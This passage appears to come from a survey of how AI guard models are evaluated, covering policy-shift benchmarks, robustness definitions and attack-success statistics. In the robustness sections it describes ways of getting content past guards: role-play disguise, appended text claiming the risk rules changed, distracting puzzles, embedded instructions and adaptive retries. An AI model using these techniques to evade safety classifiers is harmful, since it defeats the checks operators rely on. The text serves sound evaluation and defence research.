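The most thorough test with flip pairs is PolicyShiftBench, which Song, Xu and colleagues (*PolicyShiftGuard*, 2026) built from 265 images and 28 policies. The policies cover seven risk categories, including nudity, privacy and regulated goods, in settings such as social media, journalism and medical education. The benchmark has 2,000 items, each pairing an image with a combination of policies. Each image appears in between seven and eight items on average, and all but three images are allowed in some items and prohibited in others.

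For example, one privacy policy is for sharing photos on social media and permits recognisable faces and licence plates, while another is for street-view maps and forbids both. A holiday selfie is fine under the first policy but violates the second.

Song and colleagues had three AI models answer factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a recognisable face, and took the majority answer. Fixed rules then turned these answers into a verdict for each policy. When a verdict flips between policies, researchers can therefore trace the change to a specific difference between two rules. People who took the test without seeing the labels answered correctly about 89% of the time, so a perfect score is probably unrealistic.

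To calculate the pair score, which they call the Policy Shift Score, Song and colleagues

1. group all items that have the same image and the same risk category in question
2. form every possible pair within the group in which one policy forbids the image and the other permits it
3. count a pair as correct only if the guard gets both verdicts right
4. take the share of correct pairs in each group and average it over all groups.

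For example, an image might appear with three policies that forbid it and two that permit it, which makes six pairs. A guard that judges the image correctly under two of the forbidding policies and one of the permitting policies gets three of five items right (60%), but it gets both policies right in only two of the six pairs (33%). Averaging in the last step keeps images with many policies from dominating the result.

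These are some of the results, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark:

| Model | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (general model) | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (guard) | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B (guard) | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B (guard) | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (general model) | 70.6% | 50.6% |
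| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (guard) | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Half of the items are violations, so flagging every image would give an F1 of about 67% and a pair score of zero. GPT-5.4 has a slightly lower F1 than Qwen2.5-VL-3B and about the same F1 as the two GuardReasoner models, but its pair score shows that it adjusts to the policy far more often than any of them. The first four models in the table have pair scores well below the 25% expected from random answers, so they must usually give an image the same verdict whatever the policy.

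It is surprising to see SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B on that list, because it comes from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, which studies adaptation to new policies. The policies in that paper differ mainly in their categories, whereas PolicyShiftBench changes the boundaries and exceptions within a category. The model's pair score of 4.0% suggests that training on one kind of policy change doesn't carry over to the other.

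Reasoning before the verdict helped some general models but made them slower. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's pair score rose from 18.6% to 29.8%, while its time per image rose from about 0.1 to 13 seconds.

PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained themselves, has an advantage because its training included 1,908 pairs of the kind used in the test. In each pair, the same image appears under a policy that forbids it and under one that permits it. One part of the training penalises the guard unless its "violation" score is higher under the forbidding policy by a set margin. When Song and colleagues left this part out but kept the same pairs, the larger version's average F1 dropped from 76.9% to 59.2%.

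Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies that also appear in the guard's training, and the other half uses 12 held-out policies, so comparing the two shows how well the guard handles unfamiliar policies. From the first half to the second, the larger version's F1 fell from 86.8% to 67.0%, but its pair score fell only from 73.8% to 70.4%.

The small drop in the pair score offers only limited reassurance. Three of the seven categories, including privacy, have only one held-out policy each, so images in those categories seem to have no second policy to form a pair with. This would exclude the most unusual held-out policy, written for a bank's identity checks, which forbids every image without an identity document or bank card, even a landscape photo. Images tested under this policy count towards F1 but probably not towards the pair score, which may explain part of the difference.

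Even the held-out policies in PolicyShiftBench use the same seven categories and factual questions as the training policies. The benchmark therefore measures how well a guard adjusts to changed boundaries within those categories much better than it measures how well the guard handles new kinds of violation. It also covers only still images, and its policies are mostly in English and neatly written in a uniform format, so it can't show how a text guard would handle an operator's hastily written rule.

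### Telling neighbouring harms apart

Mistral's adaptability benchmark for Shieldstral also consists of pairs, but in each pair the question stays the same and the content changes. The benchmark has 52 narrow "leaf" categories, grouped into 26 subcategories and 12 broad classes. The developers wrote one fixed question for each leaf category, subcategory and class, 90 in total.

For each category, a language model rewrote a harmless text twice, once to violate that category (the positive) and once to violate only a neighbouring category (the negative). In an example from *Shieldstral*, the question is whether a text describes deliberate physical harm. The positive describes physical violence and the negative describes a kidnapping. A second language model checked the samples and discarded those that didn't match their labels.

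Both texts are harmful, so a guard that flags harm in general gets only one of them right. A guard could get this pair right without using the question if it treated violence as more serious than kidnapping. But the benchmark also has a question about kidnapping, with violence as the neighbouring category, and the same guard would get both of those texts wrong. A high score across all the questions is therefore good evidence that the guard uses the question.

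On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Guards that were not designed for changing policies did much worse. Qwen3Guard, for example, scored 62.6% on the broad class of physical harm and 67.5% on hate and harassment. A guard that flagged everything would score about the same on a test where half the items are violations.

Scores vary widely between individual questions, which the averages don't show. On the subcategory of attacks on groups, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 65.0% and Shieldstral 93.9%. On state security, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 91.1% and Shieldstral 74.4%. If an operator adds one rule, the guard's score on that rule could be 25 points below its published average.

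Mistral's developers write that a test of adaptability needs both policies that have drifted from the training categories and entirely new ones. Their benchmark mostly contains the drifted kind. They count 10 of its 12 broad classes as having loose counterparts in Shieldstral's training, and in their detailed comparison they match all 12 to training categories. Drug crime, for instance, is a separate class in the benchmark but was part of the general crime class in training.

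The narrow categories differ more, and none corresponds exactly to one in training. Privacy has two narrow categories in training and four in the test, while hate and harassment goes from fifteen to four. Shieldstral is therefore unlikely to have succeeded by memorising labels, but its training covered most of the harms in the test.

The test omits one broad class from training, which covers jailbreaks and similar attacks on AI systems, because other benchmarks already cover it. The remaining classes are still familiar from training. The benchmark therefore has no category for recognising such attacks, and the 91.3% score doesn't measure how Shieldstral handles disguised content.

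The benchmark is thus a good test of regrouped harms. It is much less informative about exceptions, because each question is about whether some harmful thing is present, and none covers when that thing is allowed. A rule such as "no medical advice, except general information about side effects" would need a different test.

### Rules from outside safety

DynaBench, DynaGuard's test set, uses held-out rules that are further from familiar harms. It has 543 conversations, and its policies have a median of 10 rules, compared with 4 in training.

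People planned each test conversation and used language models to help write it. In one, a gym's chatbot must not reveal when members have appointments. A user asks for morning slots if a certain member has a session on a given day, and for afternoon slots otherwise. The chatbot breaks the rule by offering afternoon slots, which reveals that the member has no session that day. In another, the rule forbids tax haven topics such as shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a Cayman Islands company that sells seashells. This conversation complies, but a guard that reacts to keywords would flag it.

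Some test policies are stricter or looser than ordinary safety taxonomies. Hoover and colleagues call policies "Ultra Safety" if they forbid language that those taxonomies accept, and "Anti Safety" if they allow language that might count as harmful under them, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

They compared each model's F1 on DynaBench with its average F1 on six established safety benchmarks:

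| Model | Safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |

GuardReasoner has the highest average on the safety benchmarks but one of the lowest scores on DynaBench. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no special training as a guard, scores almost three times as high on DynaBench's new rules. About half of the test conversations contain violations, so F1 scores of 13% to 22% mean that the last three guards missed most of them. They would be expected to miss these violations if they were looking for harm, since a gym appointment isn't harmful.

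DynaGuard's score on DynaBench is harder to interpret because the benchmark mixes unfamiliar rules with difficult reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version was wrong on 73.4% of items that required factual knowledge and 53.4% of those that required counting, but on only 1.4% of those with industry-specific policies. Many of its errors probably have little to do with how new the rules are.

DynaBench also has a gap that flip pairs would fill. It contains both violating and compliant conversations, but it doesn't test whether the verdict on a conversation changes when the policy does. *LPG* (2026), a paper on a different guard, reports a test of this. The researchers took items that violated a policy and deleted only the rules that each item broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". They measured how often each model's verdict changed accordingly:

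| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdict correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

The test favours models that lean towards "safe", which may have helped the plain version of Qwen3-4B. The version with reasoning is a fairer comparison because its F1 with the full policy was almost the same as DynaGuard's. It changed its verdict more than twice as often as DynaGuard, which often still reported a violation after the rule was gone. DynaGuard may have learned from its thousands of training conversations what a violation typically looks like, and flagged such conversations even when no remaining rule applied.

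A guard can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a test that only records "violation" or "no violation" won't reveal it. *SafePyramid* therefore requires the complete set of violated rules. Guards that can't produce such a list judge one rule at a time, and the testers combine the answers. A guard that flags a conversation because it resembles earlier violations must still name the rule, and when the policy uses fictional concepts, it can't rely on a familiar one.

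## What it means for a guard to withstand adversarial inputs

Suppose the health service's guard has blocked a request for a diagnosis, and the user rewrites it as a scene from a play in which a doctor has to name the illness. The new message still violates the policy, so if the guard lets it through, the rule only works on users who ask plainly.

### A definition

Let G(p, x) be the guard's verdict on content x under policy p, and let A(x) be the set of all versions of x that an attacker could produce, including x itself. If x violates p, the guard is robust on x when

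G(p, x′) = "violating" for every x′ in A(x) that still violates p

This standard is very demanding because a guard fails it if even one version gets through. Testers can prove that a guard isn't robust by finding such a version. If they find none, the guard may be robust, or they may not have looked hard enough.

The definition covers only altered messages that still violate p. If a user gives up on the diagnosis and asks how to sleep better, the message has changed, but the guard should let it pass. The guard should also let a request pass if it is so garbled that it no longer asks for a diagnosis. Counting these cases as successful attacks makes the guard look weaker than it is.

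The definition also depends on what A(x) contains. A guard might withstand rewording but fail when the attacker translates the message, encodes it, or spreads it over several turns. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that before measuring, testers should state a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the range of goals attackers have, and the resources and information they can use.

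Robustness in this sense covers only violating content, so a guard that flags everything is perfectly robust even though it is useless. A robustness figure should therefore be reported with a false-positive rate.

Consistency is a related but weaker property. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) requires a guard to give a chatbot's reply and all its paraphrases the same label. The paraphrases come from a language model, not an attacker, and the model then checks that the meaning has stayed the same. In one example, a guard gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, where 1 means safe, so it labelled the second unsafe.

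Pinneri and Louizos tested six guards and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. For replies that a guard had confidently called safe, this happened less than 1% of the time. For replies it had confidently called unsafe, it happened 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the guard. The unsafe group was probably small, since some of its percentages are simple fractions such as one half and three quarters, but the difference is large.

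A guard can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. In one experiment, Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards to give every paraphrase in a group the group's average score. The labels changed much less often, but mainly because the scores had drifted towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by around one point. The definition above avoids this problem by requiring the verdict to be correct as well as stable.

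### Other reasons for a wrong verdict

A guard can give a wrong verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with disguise. In the health service's case, they might look like this:

| Problem | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The guard passes a plainly worded request for a diagnosis | Test the message without any alteration |
| Unfamiliar subject | It recognises such requests about skin rashes but not about tropical diseases | Compare plain requests on both subjects |
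| Sensitivity to the template | Its verdict changes when the policy comes after the message instead of before it | Keep the policy and message fixed and vary the format |
| Disagreement about the policy | It passes "Is it normal to feel tired after a flu jab?", which the testers labelled a violation | Have several people label the message using the written policy |
| Lack of robustness | It flags a plain request and passes the same request as role-play | Test both versions |

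The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Lowering the threshold may fix many ordinary errors, while disagreements about the policy need clearer policy wording. More training on disguised content probably wouldn't help with either.

To show that a disguise made a guard miss a message, a test must include both the disguised message and its plain original, because the guard might have missed the original as well.

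### Old attacks and attacks made for the guard

The simplest way to test robustness is to run a fixed set of known attacks on every guard. This takes little effort, is repeatable, and tests all guards on the same items. But developers can train on published attacks, and a guard that has learned to recognise them may do poorly against other attacks.

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, describes a chat model trained against attacks that search for text likely to make the model begin its answer with a particular phrase. The model resisted other attacks with the same aim fairly well, but remained vulnerable to one in which a second language model rewrites the whole request.

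In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the guard under test, for instance by submitting a message, looking at the verdict and trying again. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends testing a defence both with attacks kept out of training and with new adaptive attacks on the defended system. The first test shows whether the defence works across a stated range of attacks, and the second shows whether it has closed a weakness or only moved it elsewhere.

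The result of an adaptive attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability q of getting past the guard and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attempt has a q = 5% chance of success, an attacker succeeds 64% of the time with 20 attempts and almost always with 100. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator can suspend an account after repeated violations. Still, guards with attack success rates of 5% and 64% could be equally good if their testers allowed different numbers of attempts.

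Mistakes in judging success add up in the same way. Beyer and colleagues point out that each additional attempt in an attack is another chance for an automated judge to mislabel a failure as a success. One attack on chat models that they mention makes up to 60 attempts per request. If the judge were wrong in 1% of cases, independently each time, a completely ineffective attack would appear to succeed on 45% of requests. Guard testers can observe directly whether the guard passed a message, but someone still has to judge whether the altered message violates the policy.

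Developers have started to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. *SelfGrader* (2026), for example, presents a jailbreak detector and tests it against methods that rewrite their prompts using feedback from both the main model and the guard. The detector held up well against these methods and against an automated search directed at the guard itself. These results are better evidence than a fixed set of test prompts alone would be, but the developers chose the methods and the number of attempts, and an attacker with more time or a different idea might succeed more often.

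### How to read an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of violating items that pass the guard after being altered. Some testers compute it over all violating items, while others include only those the guard flagged before the alteration, and this choice can change which of two guards appears more robust.

Imagine that testers run two guards on the same 100 violating messages, first in plain form and then disguised:

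| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in plain form | 95 | 50 |
| Of these, lost under attack | 38 | 10 |
| Still flagged under attack | 57 | 40 |
| Attack success rate, flagged items only | 40% | 20% |
| Attack success rate, all items | 43% | 60% |

If testers count only the items that each guard flagged at first, B looks twice as robust as A. But A still catches 57 disguised violations and B only 40, because B had already missed half of the messages before anyone disguised them. Provided that items missed in plain form stay missed, the relation is

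recall under attack = recall × (1 − attack success rate on flagged items)

which gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 for A and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 for B. An operator who faces determined users should care most about these figures, together with the false-positive rates, which the table leaves out.

B's lower rate may not mean that it handles disguise better. B probably flagged the 50 most blatant messages, while A also flagged 45 subtler ones, which are easier to disguise. Suppose a guard computes its score from the values for "yes" and "no", and an attack lowers the value for "yes" relative to "no" by 2. A message that scored 0.98 would drop to 0.87 and still be flagged at a threshold of 0.5, but one that scored 0.60 would drop to 0.17 and pass. The success rate of the same attack on the same guard can therefore vary widely with how clear the violations are.

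Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing A's 43% of all items with B's 20% of flagged items would violate the same condition.

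Robustness is hard to measure accurately, even with a clear definition. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one chat model several times, with small changes to settings such as the chat template or numerical precision. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, but only 47% of the time without a system message. In a separate study of more than five million replies, they found that two widely used automated judges could differ by up to 25% on particular attacks. These experiments tested chat models, but guards also have templates and settings that testers can get wrong.

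Many test sets are also small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. They acknowledge the counterargument that small sets require fewer resources and are often sufficient when the effect is large. One group needed only 50 prompts to show that adaptive attacks succeed very often. But 150 prompts are too few for an operator choosing between two guards whose rates differ by ten points.

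### Nineteen guards and a thousand rules

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as Poly-Guard, is the most extensive attack test of guards that starts from written policies. It uses more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including social media, finance, law, education and cybersecurity. The documents include platforms' community guidelines, bar association rules and the EU's AI Act.

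A software agent collected the documents, and language models split them into more than 1,000 individual rules. Models with little safety training then wrote content that violates each rule. A further prompt turned each violating item into a permitted one with as few changes as possible, for example by changing its purpose from committing fraud to warning about it. In finance, 706 rules led to 7,060 requests, half of them violations. The full benchmark has more than 100,000 items.

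Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards in their default configurations, so the guards applied their usual policies while the labels followed the collected rules. This mismatch explains some very low scores. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, for instance, had a recall of 0% on finance, probably because it was not built to detect financial misconduct. An operator can learn a lot from that score about what the service covers, but nothing about how it handles disguised inputs.

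To test the guards against attacks, Kang and colleagues appended text to violating items. Some of the text claimed that the risk categories had changed, some distracted the guard with an unrelated puzzle, and some gave the guard direct instructions. Automated methods then refined these additions using feedback from models. The researchers measured the attack success rate for the five guards they considered most advanced, using only items that all five had flagged without the added text.

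| Guard | Average attack success rate | Lowest, by field or subfield | Highest, by field or subfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (EU data protection law) |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (EU data protection law) |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

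Because all five guards face the same items, no guard gets a lower rate just by having flagged only the most blatant violations. But the test leaves out every item that any of the five missed. The remaining items are probably easier than average, so adversarial inputs may well make the guards miss a larger share of the violations they normally catch than the test shows.

Performance on plain content was a poor guide to robustness. WildGuard and Granite Guardian performed similarly on plain finance content, with recalls of 77.1% and 74.3%, and their F1 scores imply that both had a precision of around 98% or more. Under attack, however, WildGuard lost 3.6% of the shared items, while Granite Guardian lost 84.2%.

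WildGuard's low attack success rate is harder to interpret in other fields. On online communities, one of the social media subfields, its recall was 88.3% and its F1 74.3%. With equal numbers of violating and permitted items, this means it wrongly flagged roughly half of the permitted ones. A guard that flags this many permitted items will also flag many disguised violations, so WildGuard's 10.3% attack success rate there doesn't necessarily show that it recognized them as violations. On finance, it wrongly flagged only about 1% of permitted items, which makes its result there much more convincing.

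Kang and colleagues also found that guards were more robust on severe risks. In the part of the benchmark based on the EU AI Act, the attack success rate against WildGuard was close to zero for practices that the Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, and clearly higher for risks that it regulates less strictly, such as bias in insurance. The other guards showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues suggest that severe violations are easier to recognise and that developers put less effort into robustness for milder ones.

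This fits the calculation with scores of 0.98 and 0.60, since an attack has to lower the score of an obvious violation much further to get it through. However, the finding rests on one law, and the categories differ in subject as well as severity. If it holds more widely, operators' house rules could be harder to enforce under attack. A request for a diagnosis, for example, is a mild violation by most standards, so a guard would probably flag it with less confidence, and an attack could more easily get it through.

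### Ten guards on 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten freely available guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources, including jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. He also tested them on 145 prompts that he created for the study, which nobody could have trained on. Many of these new prompts present a request as academic research or a company's security check.

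Qwen3Guard-8B, made by Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young concludes that benchmark scores can mislead and that guards should be chosen mainly for their ability to generalise. He suggests that the guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the test prompts, though he says he can't prove the latter.

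Accuracies on the two sets are difficult to compare because the sets have very different proportions of harmful prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are labelled harmful and 10 benign, so a guard that flagged everything would be right 93% of the time. The same guard would be right on only about 62% of the public set, which includes 500 harmless conversations, so by Young's measure it would generalise better than any guard he tested.

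The study's prompt counts are also inconsistent. The rows of its source table add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445, because the benign column adds up to 610 instead of 510. The published accuracies fit the smaller total, so Young probably did not use 100 benign prompts that the table lists under JailbreakBench, an established benchmark.

Given 510 benign prompts, we can estimate recall on each set from the published figures. The estimates below assume that each guard handled the 10 benign new prompts about as well as benign prompts in general. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated recall on the new prompts could be off by up to about seven points.

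| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell as much as its accuracy, so the different mix of harmful and harmless conversations in the two sets doesn't explain its drop. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because of that mix. The public set contained hundreds of harmless conversations, which Llama Guard 3 almost always let through, and the new set contained hardly any. It missed about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. A small gap in recall between the sets is therefore not enough reason to choose a guard, since the guard may do equally badly on both.

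It is also unclear whether the labels are right. One sample prompt asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign, and another asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. In a third, a customer asks for a refund after missing a shop's return deadline because of a death in the family. A refund might break the shop's rules, but it is hard to see why a general safety guard should flag the request. Young reports very high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards were following other policies.

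For the business-framed prompts, the guards' combined error rate was 96.8%, but they called the prompt safe in only 87.3% of cases. In most of the remaining errors, the guard presumably gave no verdict that the software could read. Young found that two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, one of them in 13.6% of its responses. The practical effect depends on whether the operator's system blocks a message or lets it through when the verdict is missing.

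Even with perfect labels, the study would not measure adversarial robustness as defined above, because the new prompts have no plain versions for comparison. Qwen3Guard may have missed them because of the professional framing, because the subjects were unfamiliar, or because its policy permits some of them. Young lists a change in the type of content as one possible explanation. The 57-point gap is too large to be chance, and it is a good reason to distrust scores on public prompts. To measure how much the framing contributed, testers would have to state the same requests plainly and count how many the guard flags only in that form.

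### When a stable score is a bad sign

Young also tested how sensitive five of the guards are to the template, meaning the instructions and format that surround the content. He ran each with seven templates, six written for particular guards and one generic. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. Young takes Qwen3Guard's narrow range as evidence that it has learned general safety concepts and doesn't depend on particular wording.

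The range is about as small as it could be. With its own template, Qwen3Guard scored 85.3% in the main test and 85.8% in this one, so just repeating the test can apparently change the score by half a point.

But a guard that ignored the template would get the same stable score. Qwen3Guard may have recognised the same task in seven different forms, or it may have classified the content using only what it learned in training. Ignoring the template is fairly harmless for a fixed-taxonomy guard and could even help, since a badly written template wouldn't confuse it. For the health service it would be a serious problem, because the rule against diagnoses would be in the instructions and so have no effect.

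A guard's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change. If a guard is wrong on 14% of items with each of two templates, the errors could be on the same items or on entirely different ones. In the second case, 28% of its verdicts changed between templates. Testers should therefore count how many verdicts change, not just measure accuracy.

Evaluations should also include flip pairs, which test the same content under two policies with opposite correct verdicts. A guard that ignores its instructions can pass a test that only varies the format, but it can't get both halves of a flip pair right. Qwen3Guard's weak results on Mistral's adaptability benchmark suggest that it may well be stable across templates because it makes little use of the instructions in them.

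## Do the two aims conflict? The argument and its objections

Qwen3Guard's accuracy may have stayed steady in Young's template test because the guard makes little use of its instructions. If so, a guard that does follow its instructions might be easier to fool, and an operator would have to give up some robustness to get adaptation. This section first defines what it means for one guard to have both abilities, then gives several reasons to expect a conflict and an answer to each.

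### Four cases and three claims

A policy is either known to the guard from training or new to it, and a message is either plain or disguised. That makes four cases. Here they are with imaginary recall figures for two guards:

| Case | Example of a violation | Guard C | Guard D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known policy, plain message | Request for a weapon | 90% | 90% |
| Known policy, disguised message | The same request as fiction | 72% | 72% |
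| New policy, plain message | Request for a diagnosis | 80% | 80% |
| New policy, disguised message | The same request as a scene from a play | 64% | 40% |

The weakest claim is that a guard passes two separate tests, one with plain messages under new policies and one with disguised messages under known policies. C and D do equally well on both. Most published results support no stronger claim. For example, *CourtGuard*'s test on Wikipedia vandalism used a new policy, while Poly-Guard's attack test used violations the guards had already flagged under their usual policies.

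A stronger claim is that attacks make the guard miss no larger a share of the violations it would otherwise catch under new policies than under known ones. Suppose that violations missed in plain form are also missed when disguised. Under the known policy, disguise then makes both guards lose 20% of the violations they had caught (18 of 90). Under the new policy, C again loses 20% (16 of 80), but D loses 50% (40 of 80). The claim is true of C but not of D, even though both get the same results in the two separate tests. It only compares losses, so it would also hold for a guard that loses 90% under every policy. An operator therefore needs good results in the separate tests as well.

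The strongest claim is that the guard withstands adaptive attacks under any reasonable policy, meaning one clear enough for careful readers to agree on the verdicts. In the notation used earlier, G(p, x′) must be "violating" for every such policy p and every violating version x′ that an attacker could produce. This claim already fails for known policies, since all five guards that Kang and colleagues attacked let some disguised violations through, and that failure can be explained without a conflict with adaptation. The argument for a conflict therefore matters most for the equal-cost claim, which concerns whether being new makes a rule easier to evade.

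### A new rule has no attacks to learn from

Developers make guard models robust largely by training them on disguised violations, and no such examples exist yet for the health service's new rule. If the guard learned each combination of disguise and subject, such as role-play that hides a request for a weapon, separately from the others, the new rule starts with no protection against disguised violations.

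Some evidence suggests that robustness depends on the subject. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time against a chat model. Safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to attack, but attacks involving harassment and bullying still needed about five times as much computation as those involving cybercrime. The improvement from safety training was large for harassment and misinformation but small or absent in other categories, so the difference isn't just that some subjects are harder to protect. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the training data covers some categories over three times as much as others. A category with no coverage might therefore be even easier to attack, though the paper did not test one.

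Training on policies can have similarly local effects. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark's training set to a small guard's training data raised the guard's score on that benchmark's test set from 64.78 to 70.26. The guard improved only slightly on two other benchmarks, one of which was DynaBench.

In reply, a disguise may be recognisable whatever harm it hides. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tests this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. For each of five kinds of harm, the researchers took 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals and estimated a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two. They used this direction to defend the model against attacks involving the other four kinds. On average, the attack success rates were within 1.8 percentage points of those with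 the paper's main direction.

Protection still varied by type of harm. With the direction taken from self-harm examples, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time for animal harm and 24.6% for financial harm. But the method apparently defended against disguised requests for a harm about as well as usual even without examples of that harm.

A chat model's internal activity can also show signs of harm even when an attack has fooled the model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses these signs as a detector, without further training. Across ten datasets, the detector scored 0.888 on average with Llama-3-8B, slightly above WildGuard's 0.880 and Qwen3Guard's 0.877. With Llama-2-7B it scored only 0.752, so its performance depends heavily on the model.

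Both results concern harms that chat models already learn to refuse. A request for a diagnosis is harmless by most standards, so the main model may have no refusal to compare with and no internal sign of harm to detect. Recognising the disguise wouldn't be enough either, because many people use role-play innocently and a guard that flagged all of it would have a high false-positive rate. The guard would have to work out what the user is requesting through the role-play and compare that with the new rule. This seems possible for a capable language model, but neither paper tests it.

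Research on image classifiers offers a closer parallel to new policies. CLIP matches images with text, so users can name new classes in words without retraining it, much as operators write new rules. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) trains CLIP on deliberately altered images from one dataset, then attacks it on datasets it was not trained on. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), the robustness CLIP learns from this kind of training carries over to other datasets. The comparison is limited because these attacks make pixel changes too small for people to see, whereas someone who rewrites a request as a play changes nearly all of the text while still asking for the same thing.

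Even if a guard model can recognize a familiar disguise on new subjects, it may not recognize new disguises. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of chat models, found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst jailbreak test categories. It concludes that resistance to one style of attack offers almost no guarantee of resistance to another. The gap doesn't quite prove this, because some styles may be harder for every model. But it is a good reason not to infer a model's result on one disguise from its result on another, under new or old policies.

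The idea that a new rule starts with less protection is still a conjecture for guard models. The measurements that support it, and most of the measurements against it, come from chat models.

### Text to follow and text to judge

A policy-conditioned guard has to follow the policy in its input, but the message it is checking might also contain instructions or false claims about the rules. A guard that is very good at following its input might act on those too.

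This is a known problem for language models that judge other text. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) attributes it to the instruction-following ability that makes these models useful. Jev is a model that answers a developer's written questions about a text. Its maker warns that adversarial content can change its answers, but *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) notes that the warning comes without measurements.

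However, the two requirements are compatible. The guard's verdict should change when an operator adds a sentence to the policy, and stay the same when a user puts that sentence in a message. The guard can meet both requirements if it learns to treat text in the policy differently from text in a message.

Feng and colleagues designed AdaGuard's input format to make this separation. It puts the trusted policy in the system instruction and the record of the agent's actions in a marked, untrusted region. Instructions inside the record count only as evidence. A malicious instruction doesn't establish a violation by itself, because the guard is judging the agent. If an email tells an agent to forward a confidential file and the agent ignores the instruction, the agent has complied with the policy.

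Markers only help if the model has learned to follow them. Feng and colleagues measured how accurately AdaGuard applies policies, but not how well the separation holds when someone writes a record to mislead the guard. The closest evidence is indirect but discouraging. In OpenAI's chat tests, both gpt-oss-safeguard models followed higher-ranking instructions less reliably than their general counterparts did. Training a guard to apply written policies evidently doesn't teach it this separation automatically.

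A fixed taxonomy doesn't remove the problem either. Kang and colleagues' attacks, some of which used such text, got many violations past guards applying their usual policies. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from using language models as guards. An editable policy might make it worse, but measuring this would require comparing otherwise similar guards with and without one.

### Which changes should a guard ignore?

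To withstand disguises, a guard has to ignore changes that don't affect whether a message violates the policy. But it also has to react to changes that do, even small ones, to apply the policy accurately. Training it to do one may make it worse at the other.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a classifier too sensitive if a small change to an image alters its answer but not the correct label, and too invariant if a small change alters the correct label but not the classifier's answer.

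Training against the first error usually means telling the classifier to give the same answer for everything within some distance ε of an example. The difficulty lies in the choice of distance. Suppose the health service measured it by the number of changed words:

| Message | Distance from the first message | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Do I have shingles?" | None | Violating |
| "What is shingles?" | Small | Permitted |
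| A scene in which a doctor must name the user's illness | Large | Violating |

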